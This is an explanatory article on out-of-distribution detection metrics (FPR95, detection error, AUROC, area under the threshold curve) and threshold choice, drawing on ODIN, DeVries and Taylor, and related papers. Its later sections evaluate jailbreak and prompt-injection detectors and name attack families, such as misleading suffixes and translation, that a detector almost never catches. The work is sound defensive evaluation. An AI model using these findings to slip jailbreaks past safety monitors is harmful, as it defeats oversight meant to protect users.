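Some papers report the true negative rate (TNR) at 95 percent TPR, which is 100 percent minus FPR95. When normal images are the positive class, this is the detection rate at a 5 percent false alarm rate. By this measure, ODIN improves detection from 65.3 to 95.7 percent. The result depends on which class is positive, and for the bell-curve detector, TNR at 95 percent TPR is 75.1 percent when normal inputs are positive and 38.6 percent when deceptive inputs are positive.

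The relative size of an improvement depends on whether it is calculated from FPR95 or from its complement, the true negative rate (TNR). ODIN's FPR95 is 88 percent lower than that of softmax and its TNR is 47 percent higher, but both differ by 30.4 percentage points. Wang and colleagues report a 34 percent improvement in FPR95 on a network of Twitch users, from 81.2 to 46.6 percent. That figure is in percentage points; the relative reduction is 43 percent.

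A further name appears when authors fix the TNR instead of the TPR. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues count OOD images as positive and list ODIN's 4.30 percent as a false negative rate (FNR) at 95 percent TNR. It is the same quantity that Liang and colleagues call FPR at 95 percent TPR:

| Held fixed | Measured | Name if normal is positive | Name if deceptive is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% false alarms | miss rate | FPR at 95% TPR | FNR at 95% TNR |
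| 5% misses | false-alarm rate | FNR at 95% TNR | FPR at 95% TPR |

### Both readings in 2026

Researchers define FPR95 in different ways. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) defines it almost exactly as the ODIN paper did, as the share of OOD inputs "misclassified as positive (in-distribution (ID))", which is a miss rate. *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines it as "the rate of misclassifying ID samples as OOD", which is a false-alarm rate.

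Wang and colleagues also report the metric as a false-alarm rate, so on the Twitch data their improved detector still flags 46.6 percent of normal users when it catches 95 percent of the OOD ones. If 46.6 percent were a miss rate instead, the detector would catch just over half of the OOD users while flagging only 5 percent of the normal ones.

They describe AUROC, the area under the precision-recall curve and FPR95 as "independent of the threshold". For FPR95 this is true only in that nobody has to choose a number on the score's scale. The 95 percent requirement and the test data together determine the threshold, which Wang and colleagues draw as a dashed line in their plots of the scores.

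The two readings also require different data to set the threshold. For the miss-rate reading, a developer needs only normal inputs, which are usually plentiful. The false-alarm reading requires a sample of the deceptive inputs that the detector is supposed to catch, and the threshold changes whenever that sample does.

*MorphSNN* uses both readings in one appendix. It sets the detector's threshold at the 95th percentile of the normal training scores and calls this a 95 percent true positive rate, which treats normal inputs as the positive class. It later defines FPR95 as the share of normal inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95 percent of OOD inputs.

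The published FPR95 values are almost certainly miss rates, despite the definition, because they match fractions of the OOD recordings. The normal data consist of 288 recordings of hand gestures, so a share of them can be 1.74 percent (five recordings) or 2.08 percent (six), but nothing in between. The reported FPR95 is 1.90 percent, or exactly 19 out of 1,000, when the OOD data are 1,000 recordings from CIFAR10-DVS, a version of CIFAR-10 for event cameras. With 914 recordings from another dataset as the OOD data, it is 0.55 percent, or 5 out of 914. The results for the four other detectors in the comparison also fit the OOD counts.

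### Why 95 percent?

Liang and colleagues define their metric at 95 percent without giving a reason. The number may come from statistics, where 5 percent is the customary significance level. The parallel is close if FPR95 is read as a miss rate. The detector then tests the hypothesis that an input is normal and wrongly rejects it for 5 percent of normal inputs, and FPR95 is the probability of failing to reject it when the input is not normal. But a convention for judging experiments is no basis for deciding how many false alarms are acceptable in a hospital or a car.

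Humblot-Renaux and colleagues note that 95 percent is typical but that researchers sometimes use 80. The choice matters a great deal for the bell-curve detector:

| Required true positive rate | Miss rate (normal positive) | False-alarm rate (deceptive positive) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14.0% | 9.4% |
| 95% | 24.9% | 61.4% |
| 99% | 36.8% | 95.1% |

At a true positive rate of 80 percent, the false-alarm reading is lower than the other reading. The two are equal at about 84 percent, where the detector makes both mistakes at a rate of 15.9 percent, and at 95 percent the false-alarm reading is much higher. At 99 percent, it makes the detector look almost worthless, because some deceptive inputs have very low scores and catching nearly all of them means flagging nearly everything else.

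For a system that can tolerate false alarms on only 1 percent of normal inputs, the relevant miss rate is in the 99 percent row of the miss-rate column. Compared with the 95 percent row, that setting gives 40 fewer false alarms per 1,000 normal inputs but 119 more misses per 1,000 deceptive ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and how common deceptive inputs are.

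Stricter requirements also need more data to set the threshold reliably. With 288 normal inputs, as in *MorphSNN*'s test, a 5 percent false-alarm rate puts the threshold near the 14th-highest normal score, and a 1 percent rate puts it near the third-highest. For the bell-curve detector with 288 randomly drawn normal inputs, chance variation in the threshold alone would give the measured miss rate a standard error of about 1 percentage point when the detector must accept 80 percent of normal inputs, 2 points at 95 percent and 4 points at 99 percent.

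## What is detection error, and why does the term have two meanings?

Detection error is a weighted average of a detector's miss rate and false-alarm rate. FPR95 holds one of these rates fixed and reports the other, whereas detection error puts both into one number. For a weight *w* between 0 and 1,

$$\text{detection error} = w \times \text{miss rate} + (1-w) \times \text{false-alarm rate}$$

Papers usually set *w* to 0.5. A detector that flags everything, flags nothing or flags at random then has an error of 50 percent.

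Both rates depend on the threshold, and the formula doesn't specify one. Some papers calculate "detection error" at the threshold that passes 95 percent of normal inputs, and others at whichever threshold gives the lowest error. Below, "fixed-threshold error" refers to the first and "best-threshold error" to the second.

### Error at the 95 percent threshold

Liang and colleagues use the fixed threshold in the ODIN paper. With normal images as the positive class, they define the error as

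$$P_e = 0.5\,(1-\text{TPR}) + 0.5\,\text{FPR}, \qquad \text{TPR} = 0.95$$

Here 1 − TPR is the false-alarm rate, which is always 0.05, and FPR is the miss rate that the paper also reports as FPR95. So

$$P_e = 0.025 + \frac{\text{FPR95}}{2}$$

Their published results match this (all values in percent):

| Classifier and normal data | OOD images | Detector | FPR95 | 2.5 + half of FPR95 | Reported error |
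|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | cropped TinyImageNet | softmax | 34.7 | 19.85 | 19.9 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | cropped TinyImageNet | ODIN | 4.3 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | uniform noise | ODIN | 0.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | softmax | 99.2 | 52.1 | 52.1 |

The formula reproduces 55 of the 56 detection errors in the paper's main results, up to rounding. (The exception is 44.7 where the formula gives 44.9, presumably a slip.)

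Fixed-threshold error therefore adds no information to FPR95 and ranks detectors in the same order. Liang and colleagues note that ODIN beats softmax by a large margin on both metrics, but the two comparisons aren't independent evidence. The error can't fall below 2.5 percent, its value when FPR95 is zero.

The last row shows the noise detector from the discussion of AUROC, where it scored 84.3 percent. Its error is worse than random guessing only because the 95 percent threshold is a poor choice for this detector.

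### Error at the best threshold

DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, train a classifier to output a confidence estimate along with its label, and flag inputs with low confidence. They define detection error as the minimum over all thresholds *t*:

$$\min_t \; \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\text{miss rate}(t) + \text{false-alarm rate}(t)\right]$$

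Kimin Lee and colleagues report one minus the best-threshold error, which they call "detection accuracy", in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) and *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). A detection accuracy of 90 percent therefore means a best-threshold error of 10 percent.

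Best-threshold error has a simple meaning on the ROC plot. At a false-alarm rate of *f*, the miss rate is 1 − ROC(*f*), so with equal weights

$$\text{detection error} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 - \left(\text{ROC}(f) - f\right)\right]$$

ROC(*f*) − *f* is the height of the curve above the diagonal, where random scores would fall. The error is lowest where this gap is largest. For the ten scores used earlier to draw a ROC curve, the largest gap is 0.6, at a false-alarm rate of 0.2 and a detection rate of 0.8, so the best-threshold error is (1 − 0.6)/2, or 20 percent.

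A curve that stays close to the diagonal can't enclose much area, so a high AUROC guarantees a reasonably low best-threshold error. If the largest gap is *J*, the curve lies below both the line *f* + *J* and the top of the plot, which limits AUROC to 1 − (1 − *J*)²/2. Writing the error as (1 − *J*)/2 and rearranging gives

$$\text{best-threshold error} \le \sqrt{\frac{1-\text{AUROC}}{2}}$$

For the noise detector with an AUROC of 84.3 percent, the bound is 28 percent, so some threshold would have reduced its error from 52.1 percent to 28 percent or less.

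### Three values for one detector

The bell-curve detector from the earlier examples has three different detection errors, depending on the definition:

| Definition | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Detection error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best threshold | 1.42 | 7.8% | 21.5% | 14.6% |
| 95% TPR, normal inputs positive | 1.645 | 5.0% | 24.9% | 15.0% |
| 95% TPR, deceptive inputs positive | −0.29 | 61.4% | 5.0% | 33.2% |

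With equal numbers of both kinds of input, the best threshold is where the two bell curves cross. At that point, raising the threshold slightly would add as many misses as it removed false alarms.

Swapping which class is positive doesn't change best-threshold error with equal weights, because it only swaps the two rates in the average. It can change fixed-threshold error, for the same reason that it can change FPR95.

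The first two rows are close only because 1.645 happens to be near the best threshold. On resized TinyImageNet images, with a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, DeVries and Taylor report an FPR95 of 44.9 percent for the softmax score and a detection error of 12.8 percent. The ODIN formula would give 25.0 percent, almost twice as much. A threshold that flags 5 percent or fewer of the normal images would miss at least 44.9 percent of the OOD images, so the best threshold in that test must flag more than 5 percent of the normal images.

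### When the two definitions disagree

The 95 percent threshold is one of the candidates for the best threshold, so best-threshold error is never the higher of the two. But the gap between them varies, and sometimes it is large enough to change which detector wins. In the 2018 paper, Lee and colleagues train a DenseNet on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and use CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. They report the true negative rate at 95 percent TPR, from which we can calculate the fixed-threshold error:

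| | Softmax | ODIN | Better detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| True negative rate at 95% TPR | 69.3% | 71.7% | ODIN |
| Fixed-threshold error (calculated) | 17.9% | 16.7% | ODIN |
| Detection accuracy | 86.6% | 85.8% | softmax |
| Best-threshold error | 13.4% | 14.2% | softmax |

The same reversal occurs in four of the paper's six tests with SVHN as the normal data. Both rankings are correct, because ODIN is better for someone who can accept false alarms on 5 percent of normal images, while softmax is better for someone who weighs the two rates equally and can find the right threshold.

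*Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses the best-threshold definition, although it cites the ODIN paper for its metrics. It compares 16 ways of training a CIFAR-10 classifier, with SVHN as the OOD data. Three of them have a detection error of 8.2 percent but FPR95 values of 17.0, 25.0 and 27.9 percent. A reader who assumed ODIN's definition would infer an FPR95 of 11.4 percent for all three.

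### Checking which definition a paper used

When a paper also reports FPR95, readers can usually calculate which kind of detection error it uses. If the detection error equals 2.5 percentage points plus half of FPR95, it is probably a fixed-threshold error. If it is lower, it is a best-threshold error. If it is higher by more than rounding, there is a mistake somewhere.

Yu and Aizawa (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection by Maximum Classifier Discrepancy*, say they follow ODIN's metrics but define detection error as a minimum over thresholds. They report errors as low as 0.2 percent for their own method, which would be impossible under ODIN's definition. They also reran ODIN on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100. On resized images from LSUN, a collection of scenes, they list an FPR95 of 43.2 percent and a detection error of 24.5 percent, but with that FPR95 the error should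 be at most 24.1 percent. On resized TinyImageNet, where ODIN's FPR95 is almost the same, they list an error of only 17.2 percent. The original ODIN paper also lists 24.5 percent for LSUN, so I suspect that somebody copied the old number into the new table.

*Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mahmood, Oliva and Styner, 2020) takes its ODIN results from earlier papers, and one column mixes the two definitions. The 6.3 and 4.4 percent for resized TinyImageNet and LSUN are fixed-threshold errors from the ODIN paper. The 6.0 percent for a combined set of images is a best-threshold error from DeVries and Taylor. Next to the first two figures, the paper lists 0.0 percent for its own detector. Under ODIN's definition that would be 2.5 percent, which is still lower than ODIN's error, but by a smaller margin than in the table.

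### The best threshold needs the answers

Finding the best threshold requires knowing which test inputs are deceptive. The test data therefore determine the threshold, as they do for FPR95, although *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* calls detection accuracy "threshold-independent". Here the threshold is chosen using the test labels, which makes the resulting error optimistic.

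The best-threshold error is optimistic partly because, with few test inputs, some threshold will look good by chance. A detector that assigns scores at random should have an error of 50 percent, but on a test with five normal and five deceptive inputs its best-threshold error averages 35 percent. The average rises to 46 percent with 100 of each and 49.6 percent with 10,000 of each, so chance has little effect on the usual image benchmarks.

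The larger problem is that a developer may have no examples of the OOD inputs that the detector will meet. DeVries and Taylor tested a substitute. They set the threshold to separate normal images that the classifier labels correctly from normal images that it gets wrong, then used that threshold on OOD images. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and five sets of OOD images combined, the detection errors were:

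| Classifier | Detector | Threshold set with OOD images | Threshold set with misclassified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | softmax | 11.6% | 11.8% |
| DenseNet | learned confidence | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| Wide ResNet | softmax | 12.4% | 12.5% |
| Wide ResNet | learned confidence | 9.7% | 10.6% |
| VGG13 | softmax | 11.7% | 12.3% |
| VGG13 | learned confidence | 9.1% | 10.8% |

DeVries and Taylor consider the increase in detection error acceptable, and at most 1.8 points does seem modest. But the increase is larger for their method than for softmax on every classifier. On the DenseNet, their method does better than softmax when OOD examples are used to set the threshold, but worse when they aren't.

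### Weights and costs

A weight of 0.5 treats a miss rate of 10 percent as exactly as bad as a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. The right weight for a real system depends on how common deceptive inputs are and how much each mistake costs. If a share *π* of inputs is deceptive, a miss costs *C<sub>m</sub>* and a false alarm costs *C<sub>f</sub>*, the average cost per input is

$$\pi\, C_m \times \text{miss rate} + (1-\pi)\, C_f \times \text{false-alarm rate}$$

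Dividing by *πC<sub>m</sub>* + (1 − *π*)*C<sub>f</sub>* turns this into a detection error with weight

$$w = \frac{\pi\, C_m}{\pi\, C_m + (1-\pi)\, C_f}$$

Equal weights fit a system where half the inputs are deceptive and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, or one where 1 percent of inputs are deceptive and a miss is 99 times as bad.

Changing the weight moves the best threshold of the bell-curve detector a long way:

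| Weight on misses | Best threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Weighted error | Error without a detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.42 | 0.8% | 38.6% | 4.6% | 10% (flag nothing) |
| 0.5 | 1.42 | 7.8% | 21.5% | 14.6% | 50% (either) |
| 0.8 | 0.47 | 32.0% | 10.3% | 14.6% | 20% (flag everything) |
| 0.9 | none | 100% | 0% | 10% | 10% (flag everything) |

Detection errors computed with different weights are not comparable. The 4.6 percent in the first row isn't evidence of a better detector than the 14.6 percent in the second, because misses have so little weight in the first row that flagging nothing gives an error of only 10 percent.

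If the weight should be 0.1, using the equal-weight threshold of 1.42 gives an error of 9.2 percent, which is twice the minimum and barely better than having no detector. A weight of 0.9 would apply if half the inputs were deceptive and a miss were nine times as bad as a false alarm. At that weight, no threshold beats flagging everything, because too many deceptive inputs have scores in the normal range.

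## Why can a single threshold mislead?

FPR95 and detection error each describe a detector at one threshold, but a deployed detector often runs at a different one. Its operators may tolerate fewer false alarms than the researchers did. The researchers may also have refitted the threshold to each test set, which operators can't do because they don't know what inputs will arrive. Even at the same threshold, a detector with a false alarm rate of 5 percent on research data can have a rate over 20 percent on messages from real users.

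### When ROC curves cross

Detector A is the bell-curve detector from the earlier examples. Detector B has the same AUROC, 0.91, but its deceptive scores are less spread out (mean 1.90, standard deviation 1).

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate of A | Detection rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 33% |
| 5% | 75% | 60% |
| 10% | 80% | 73% |
| 21% | 86% | 86% |
| 40% | 92% | 95% |
| 60% | 95% | 98% |

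On a ROC plot, A's curve climbs faster from the bottom left corner, and B's curve crosses above it at a false-alarm rate of about 21 percent. To find the crossing, write *z* for Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*f*) and set the two detection rates equal:

$$\Phi(1.5 + 0.5z) = \Phi(1.90 + z) \;\Rightarrow\; z = -0.8, \quad f = \Phi(-0.8) \approx 0.21$$

A's scores on deceptive examples are widely spread, which helps it at strict thresholds and hurts it at loose ones. A test run only at 5 percent false alarms would put A ahead by 15 points and would not show that B is better at 40 percent.

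Recent tests of security detectors contain similar reversals. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested detectors of jailbreak prompts, which try to make a chatbot produce something it would normally refuse. Two of the detectors use the chatbot's internal activations. MTK compares a prompt with stored examples of harmless and harmful prompts, and the linear probe is a simple classifier trained on those examples. With Llama-3 as the chatbot, the averages over twelve kinds of attack were:

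| | MTK | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 96.2% | 93.8% |
| Detection rate, threshold set for 5% false alarms | 74.2% | 68.3% |
| Detection rate, threshold set for 1% false alarms | 17.4% | 41.6% |

MTK is ahead on AUROC and at 5 percent, but at 1 percent the probe catches more than twice as many attacks.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compares two versions of a detector that screens the text an AI agent gets back from its tools, such as emails and web pages, for instructions planted by an attacker. Giving the detector the user's request as well raised its AUROC from 0.86 to 0.91 but lowered its detection rate at 1 percent false alarms from 20.1 to 9.0 percent. Another detector the study tested, PIGuard, caught about 74 percent of attacks at its default threshold, where it flagged 20 percent of harmless tool outputs, but caught 2.1 percent of attacks at 1 percent false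 alarms.

A detector can also have a very high FPR95 but work well at other thresholds. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) reviews detectors that score every pixel of a street scene to find unexpected objects on the road. On one benchmark, a detector called LR has the best score for finding whole objects but an FPR95 of 100 percent. OOD pixels are the positive class here, so LR can catch 95 percent of them only by flagging every normal pixel too. This is probably because LR relies on a model that outlines an object only when a prompt points to it. If more than 5 percent of the OOD pixels belong to objects without an outline and all get the lowest possible score, no useful threshold catches 95 percent of the OOD pixels.

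### How often does the choice of threshold change the winner?

Even so, Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl (2023) found in *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* that choosing a detector by AUROC usually sacrifices little performance on other metrics. They ran four standard anomaly detectors with various settings on benchmarks built from 36 public datasets. For each benchmark, they picked the best detector by one metric, then calculated how far it fell short of the best possible result on another.

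| Metric used to pick the detector | Detection rate lost at 5% false alarms | Detection rate lost at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Partial AUROC, up to 5% false alarms | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Detection rate at 5% false alarms | – | 4.5% |
| Detection rate at 1% false alarms | 2.2% | – |

The losses are relative, so a loss of 4.5 percent would lower a detection rate of 80 percent to 76.4 percent. For a detector that will run at 1 percent false alarms, choosing by the detection rate at 5 percent false alarms lost almost twice as much as choosing by AUROC. Partial AUROC did better than either, probably because it focuses on strict thresholds but averages over many of them, which reduces noise.

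Škvára and colleagues nevertheless call AUROC the worst choice. But in their table, picking by the detection rate at 5 percent false alarms leads to larger losses on average than picking by AUROC. These losses are averages over many small benchmarks, so the loss on a particular one could still be large. When the training data contained 5 percent anomalies, picking by AUROC reduced the detection rate at 1 percent false alarms by 5.2 percent, about twice as much as with clean data.

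Two other comparisons find that the winner usually stays the same when the metric changes. In *OOD-RL-Bench*'s tests on a simulated moon lander, the detector with the best AUROC also had the best FPR95 for eight of nine faults. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) compared 20 detection scores in 48 settings. In 83 percent of them, the winner on a metric covering all thresholds was also in the top group by FPR95. Part of that agreement comes from FPR95 being worse at separating close competitors, as its top groups had 4.1 members on average, against 2.5 for the other metric.

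### A new threshold for every test set

Papers on OOD detection usually test a detector on several sets of OOD images and report a separate result for each set. Some metrics also use a separate threshold for each set. These include best-threshold detection error, and FPR95 when OOD inputs are the positive class. If normal inputs are the positive class, FPR95 uses the same threshold for every set.

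Suppose a detector's scores have mean 0 on normal inputs, 5 on an easy kind of OOD input and 2 on a hard kind, all with standard deviation 1. The threshold that minimizes detection error is 2.5 for the easy kind and 1 for the hard kind.

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate, easy kind | Miss rate, hard kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5, fitted to the easy kind | 0.6% | 0.6% | 69.1% |
| 1.0, fitted to the hard kind | 15.9% | 0.0% | 15.9% |
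| 1.35, best for both together | 8.9% | 0.0% | 25.8% |

A paper that refits the threshold for each kind of input would report errors of 0.6 percent on the easy kind and 15.9 percent on the hard kind, or 8.2 percent on average. The best single threshold has an average error of 10.9 percent, and a system that used the threshold fitted to the easy kind would miss more than two thirds of the hard inputs.

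Humblot-Renaux and colleagues measured this effect on two real detectors, ODIN and SNGP. SNGP uses a network designed to preserve distances between inputs, so that unfamiliar images end up far from familiar ones. Both classifiers learned from CIFAR-10, and the OOD images came from TinyImageNet, LSUN (scenes) and SVHN (house numbers). Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared three ways to set the threshold:

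- They fitted it to each OOD set, at the point where the false-alarm rate equals the miss rate.
- They set it once, so that it flags 5 percent of CIFAR-10 images.
- They set it once, where the two rates are equal on CIFAR-100, which they kept out of the final test.

| OOD images | Threshold | ODIN: false alarms | ODIN: misses | SNGP: false alarms | SNGP: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | fitted to TinyImageNet | 4.7% | 4.7% | 8.4% | 8.4% |
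| TinyImageNet | 5% of CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 4.3% | 5.0% | 14.1% |
| TinyImageNet | tuned on CIFAR-100 | 19.6% | 0.5% | 16.2% | 3.2% |
| LSUN | fitted to LSUN | 4.4% | 4.4% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| LSUN | 5% of CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 11.4% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| LSUN | tuned on CIFAR-100 | 19.6% | 1.9% | 16.2% | 0.9% |
| SVHN | fitted to SVHN | 18.5% | 18.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| SVHN | 5% of CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 50.9% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
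| SVHN | tuned on CIFAR-100 | 19.6% | 17.0% | 16.2% | 0.8% |

With a separate threshold fitted for each dataset, ODIN has an error of 4.7 percent on TinyImageNet and 18.5 percent on SVHN. A detector with a single threshold could not achieve both results, because the first requires flagging 4.7 percent of normal CIFAR-10 images and the second requires flagging 18.5 percent. At the threshold that flags 5 percent of CIFAR-10 images, ODIN misses half of the SVHN images.

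The rise in misses from 18.5 to 50.9 percent somewhat overstates the harm, since false alarms fall from 18.5 to 5 percent. The average of the two rates rises from 18.5 to 28.0 percent. On SVHN, the threshold tuned on CIFAR-100 gives almost the same result as the fitted one, but only because the two datasets happen to be about equally hard for ODIN. On TinyImageNet, the same threshold catches the last few percent of images but causes about four times as many false alarms as the fitted one.

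SNGP has almost no trouble detecting SVHN images. Its fitted threshold already flags about 5 percent of normal images, so setting the threshold to flag exactly 5 percent changes nothing. But at that setting it misses 14.1 percent of TinyImageNet images, more than three times as many as ODIN.

(One of ODIN's LSUN figures must be wrong. If ODIN misses 4.4 percent while flagging 4.4 percent of normal images, it can't miss 11.4 percent while flagging 5 percent, because a looser threshold never misses more.)

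A benchmark can refit the threshold to its own test data. Shoeb and colleagues criticize a road-obstacle benchmark that uses the test labels to pick the best threshold for classifying pixels, then applies that threshold to judge whether a detector finds whole objects. Someone deploying the detector would seldom have enough labeled obstacles to choose a threshold this way. The procedure also hides the fact that some detectors work only within a narrow range of thresholds.

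A fitted threshold still gives an upper bound on how well a detector can perform. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, fits a threshold directly to its difficult harmless prompts, and acknowledges that no deployed detector could do so. Even with this advantage, one detector couldn't get below 15.5 percent false alarms on those prompts while catching at least half of the attacks, so a better way of choosing the threshold wouldn't help it.

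### What the area under the threshold curve rewards

Written as a formula, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC) of Humblot-Renaux and colleagues is

$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\int_0^1 \text{false-alarm rate}(t)\,dt + \int_0^1 \text{miss rate}(t)\,dt\right]$$

This simplifies a good deal. A normal input with score *s* causes a false alarm at every threshold below *s*, so it adds *s* to the first integral. A deceptive input with score *s* slips through at every threshold above *s*, so it adds 1 − *s* to the second. The first integral is therefore the mean normal score, the second is one minus the mean deceptive score, and

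$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1}{2}\left[1 - (\text{mean deceptive score} - \text{mean normal score})\right]$$

AUTC depends only on the gap between the two means. For the ten scores used earlier to draw a ROC curve, the means are 0.526 and 0.214, a gap of 0.312, so AUTC is (1 − 0.312)/2, or 0.344. It is 0 if every normal input scores 0 and every deceptive input scores 1, and 0.5 if the means are equal.

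The published areas give the mean scores of the real detectors. ODIN's mean score is 0.45 for CIFAR-10 and 0.78 for TinyImageNet, a gap of 0.33. SNGP has a better AUTC because its mean scores, 0.03 and 0.50, are 0.47 apart.

Rescaling the scores changes the gap, which is a particular problem for ODIN. At its usual temperature of 1,000, the softmax confidence for ten labels is only slightly above 0.1, so one minus the confidence is close to 0.9 for every image. A mean of 0.45 for normal images suggests that someone rescaled the scores to fill the range from 0 to 1, and a different rescaling would have given ODIN a different AUTC.

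Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also point out that AUTC discourages calibrated scores. Suppose a test has equal numbers of normal and OOD images, and 30 percent of the images in some ambiguous group are OOD. A calibrated detector would give each image in the group a score of 0.3. If the detector gives them all a score *s*, each adds 0.7*s* + 0.3(1 − *s*) = 0.3 + 0.4*s* on average to the two areas. This is smallest at *s* = 0, so the best score for AUTC expresses certainty that every image in the group is normal. AUTC also weighs misses and false alarms equally, so Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend reporting the two areas separately when one type of error matters more.

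It isn't clear that a good AUTC protects against a misplaced threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues note that, when they switched from the 5 percent threshold to the one tuned on CIFAR-100, results changed most on the OOD set where each detector had its worst AUTC. Each detector also had its worst AUROC on that set, so AUROC would have predicted where results changed most just as well. The pattern reverses between detectors. On TinyImageNet, the switch changed SNGP's miss rate by 10.9 points and ODIN's by 3.8, although SNGP has the better AUTC. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues leave the question to future research and recommend reporting results at a fixed threshold alongside AUTC.

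### A threshold that fails on real traffic

A single threshold based on normal data avoids refitting, but it works only if the normal data resemble what the system will receive. If detector A's scores for normal inputs were all one standard deviation higher in real traffic, the threshold of 1.645 would flag 26 percent of those inputs instead of 5 percent. Getting back to 5 percent would require a threshold of 2.645, which would raise the miss rate from 25 to 43 percent.

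Tehabsim and colleagues found similar results with jailbreak detectors. They tested MTK, the linear probe, two other detectors that use the chatbot's internals (GradSafe and HiddenDetect), and a simpler one that flags text with improbable wording. They ran each detector with Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna. The attackers used published jailbreaks and didn't adapt them to the detectors.

For each detector and chatbot, Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold to flag 5 percent of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of ordinary instructions. They then applied that threshold to 500 harmless prompts from real users in ToxicChat.

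| Detector | False-alarm rate on ToxicChat, lowest to highest of four chatbots |
|---|---|
| MTK | 11.6–27.2% |
| Linear probe | 12.4–19.8% |
| GradSafe | 7.8–30.4% |
| HiddenDetect | 2.6–9.8% |
| Improbable wording | 12.2–17.4% |

On WildChat, a second collection of real-user prompts, the false-alarm rate exceeded 5 percent in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and chatbot. Some deviation is likely by chance when only 200 prompts are used to set the threshold, but Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance would seldom push the rate above about 9 percent. When they reset MTK's threshold using the same number of ToxicChat prompts, false alarms fell, so the mismatch between the collections matters more than the sample size. The threshold is also too low for MTK and the probe because their stored examples of harmless prompts include some from Dolly, which makes other Dolly prompts seem unusually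 harmless.

Setting the threshold on real-user prompts brought false alarms back to about 5 percent, but detection fell. With Llama-2, MTK's average detection rate dropped from 96.5 to 57.0 percent and the probe's from 95.4 to 70.5 percent. Much of the original detection rate had come from a threshold that also raised more false alarms.

The average of 57 percent also hides some attacks that MTK almost never catches. In seven of the 48 combinations of chatbot and attack family, its AUROC was at least 85 percent but its detection rate was below 20 percent:

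| Chatbot | Attack family | AUROC | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | SAA (adds a misleading suffix) | 94.2% | 11.4% |
| Llama-2 | Zulu (translates the request) | 90.2% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3 | SAA | 91.8% | 0.2% |
| Mistral | AutoDAN (evolves a template) | 92.5% | 10.8% |
| Mistral | DrAttack (splits up the request) | 92.8% | 12.4% |
| Vicuna | SAA | 85.0% | 2.6% |
| Vicuna | Zulu | 86.6% | 10.8% |

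The SAA prompts all made the same harmful request with different suffixes, so the result might have been specific to that request. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore combined SAA's method with 850 different requests. MTK caught 11.2 percent of the resulting prompts with Llama-2 and 0.7 percent with Llama-3. When they removed the suffixes, MTK caught 93.5 percent with Llama-2 and 96.9 percent with Llama-3.

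For Llama-2, the detection rate on SAA is low partly because of where the threshold happened to fall. The threshold flagged 5.4 percent of the 500 real-user prompts and caught 11.4 percent of the SAA prompts. A slightly lower threshold would have caught every SAA prompt while flagging 7.6 percent of the real-user prompts, which is only eleven more harmless prompts. Reporting only one of these detection rates would be misleading.

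MTK's results at a fixed threshold also vary with its stored examples. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew the examples at random but kept the test prompts the same, MTK's detection rate on SAA with Mistral ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Replacing a third of the harmful examples from one source with SAA-like prompts raised detection of SAA with Llama-3 from 0.2 to 100 percent, but lowered the average for the other families from 78.5 to 72.7 percent. With Mistral, the same change lowered both detection of SAA and the average for the other families.

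### Setting the threshold before the test

Results at a fixed threshold are still necessary. *OOD-RL-Bench* points out that a deployed detector runs at a single threshold, and its users have to deal with the false alarms. *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) argues that only the operating point with the highest expected utility matters, and that the rest of the curve is irrelevant. That is right for someone who knows how bad each kind of error is and what inputs the detector will receive. Readers of a published result weigh errors differently, so they also need the curve or several points on it.

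FPR95 can miss problems that show up when the threshold is chosen before the test. *OOD-RL-Bench* compares eight detectors, including PEDM, which predicts the lander's next state and scores the prediction error. PEDM has the best average AUROC and FPR95. But FPR95 uses a threshold fitted to the faults in the test. In practice, PEDM's threshold would be the highest score it gave to any held-out normal data. That threshold is so strict that the alarm takes 272 steps on average, and the longest possible delay is 334. A detector based on statistics of recent time steps has a slightly worse AUROC and FPR95 but takes only 49 steps.

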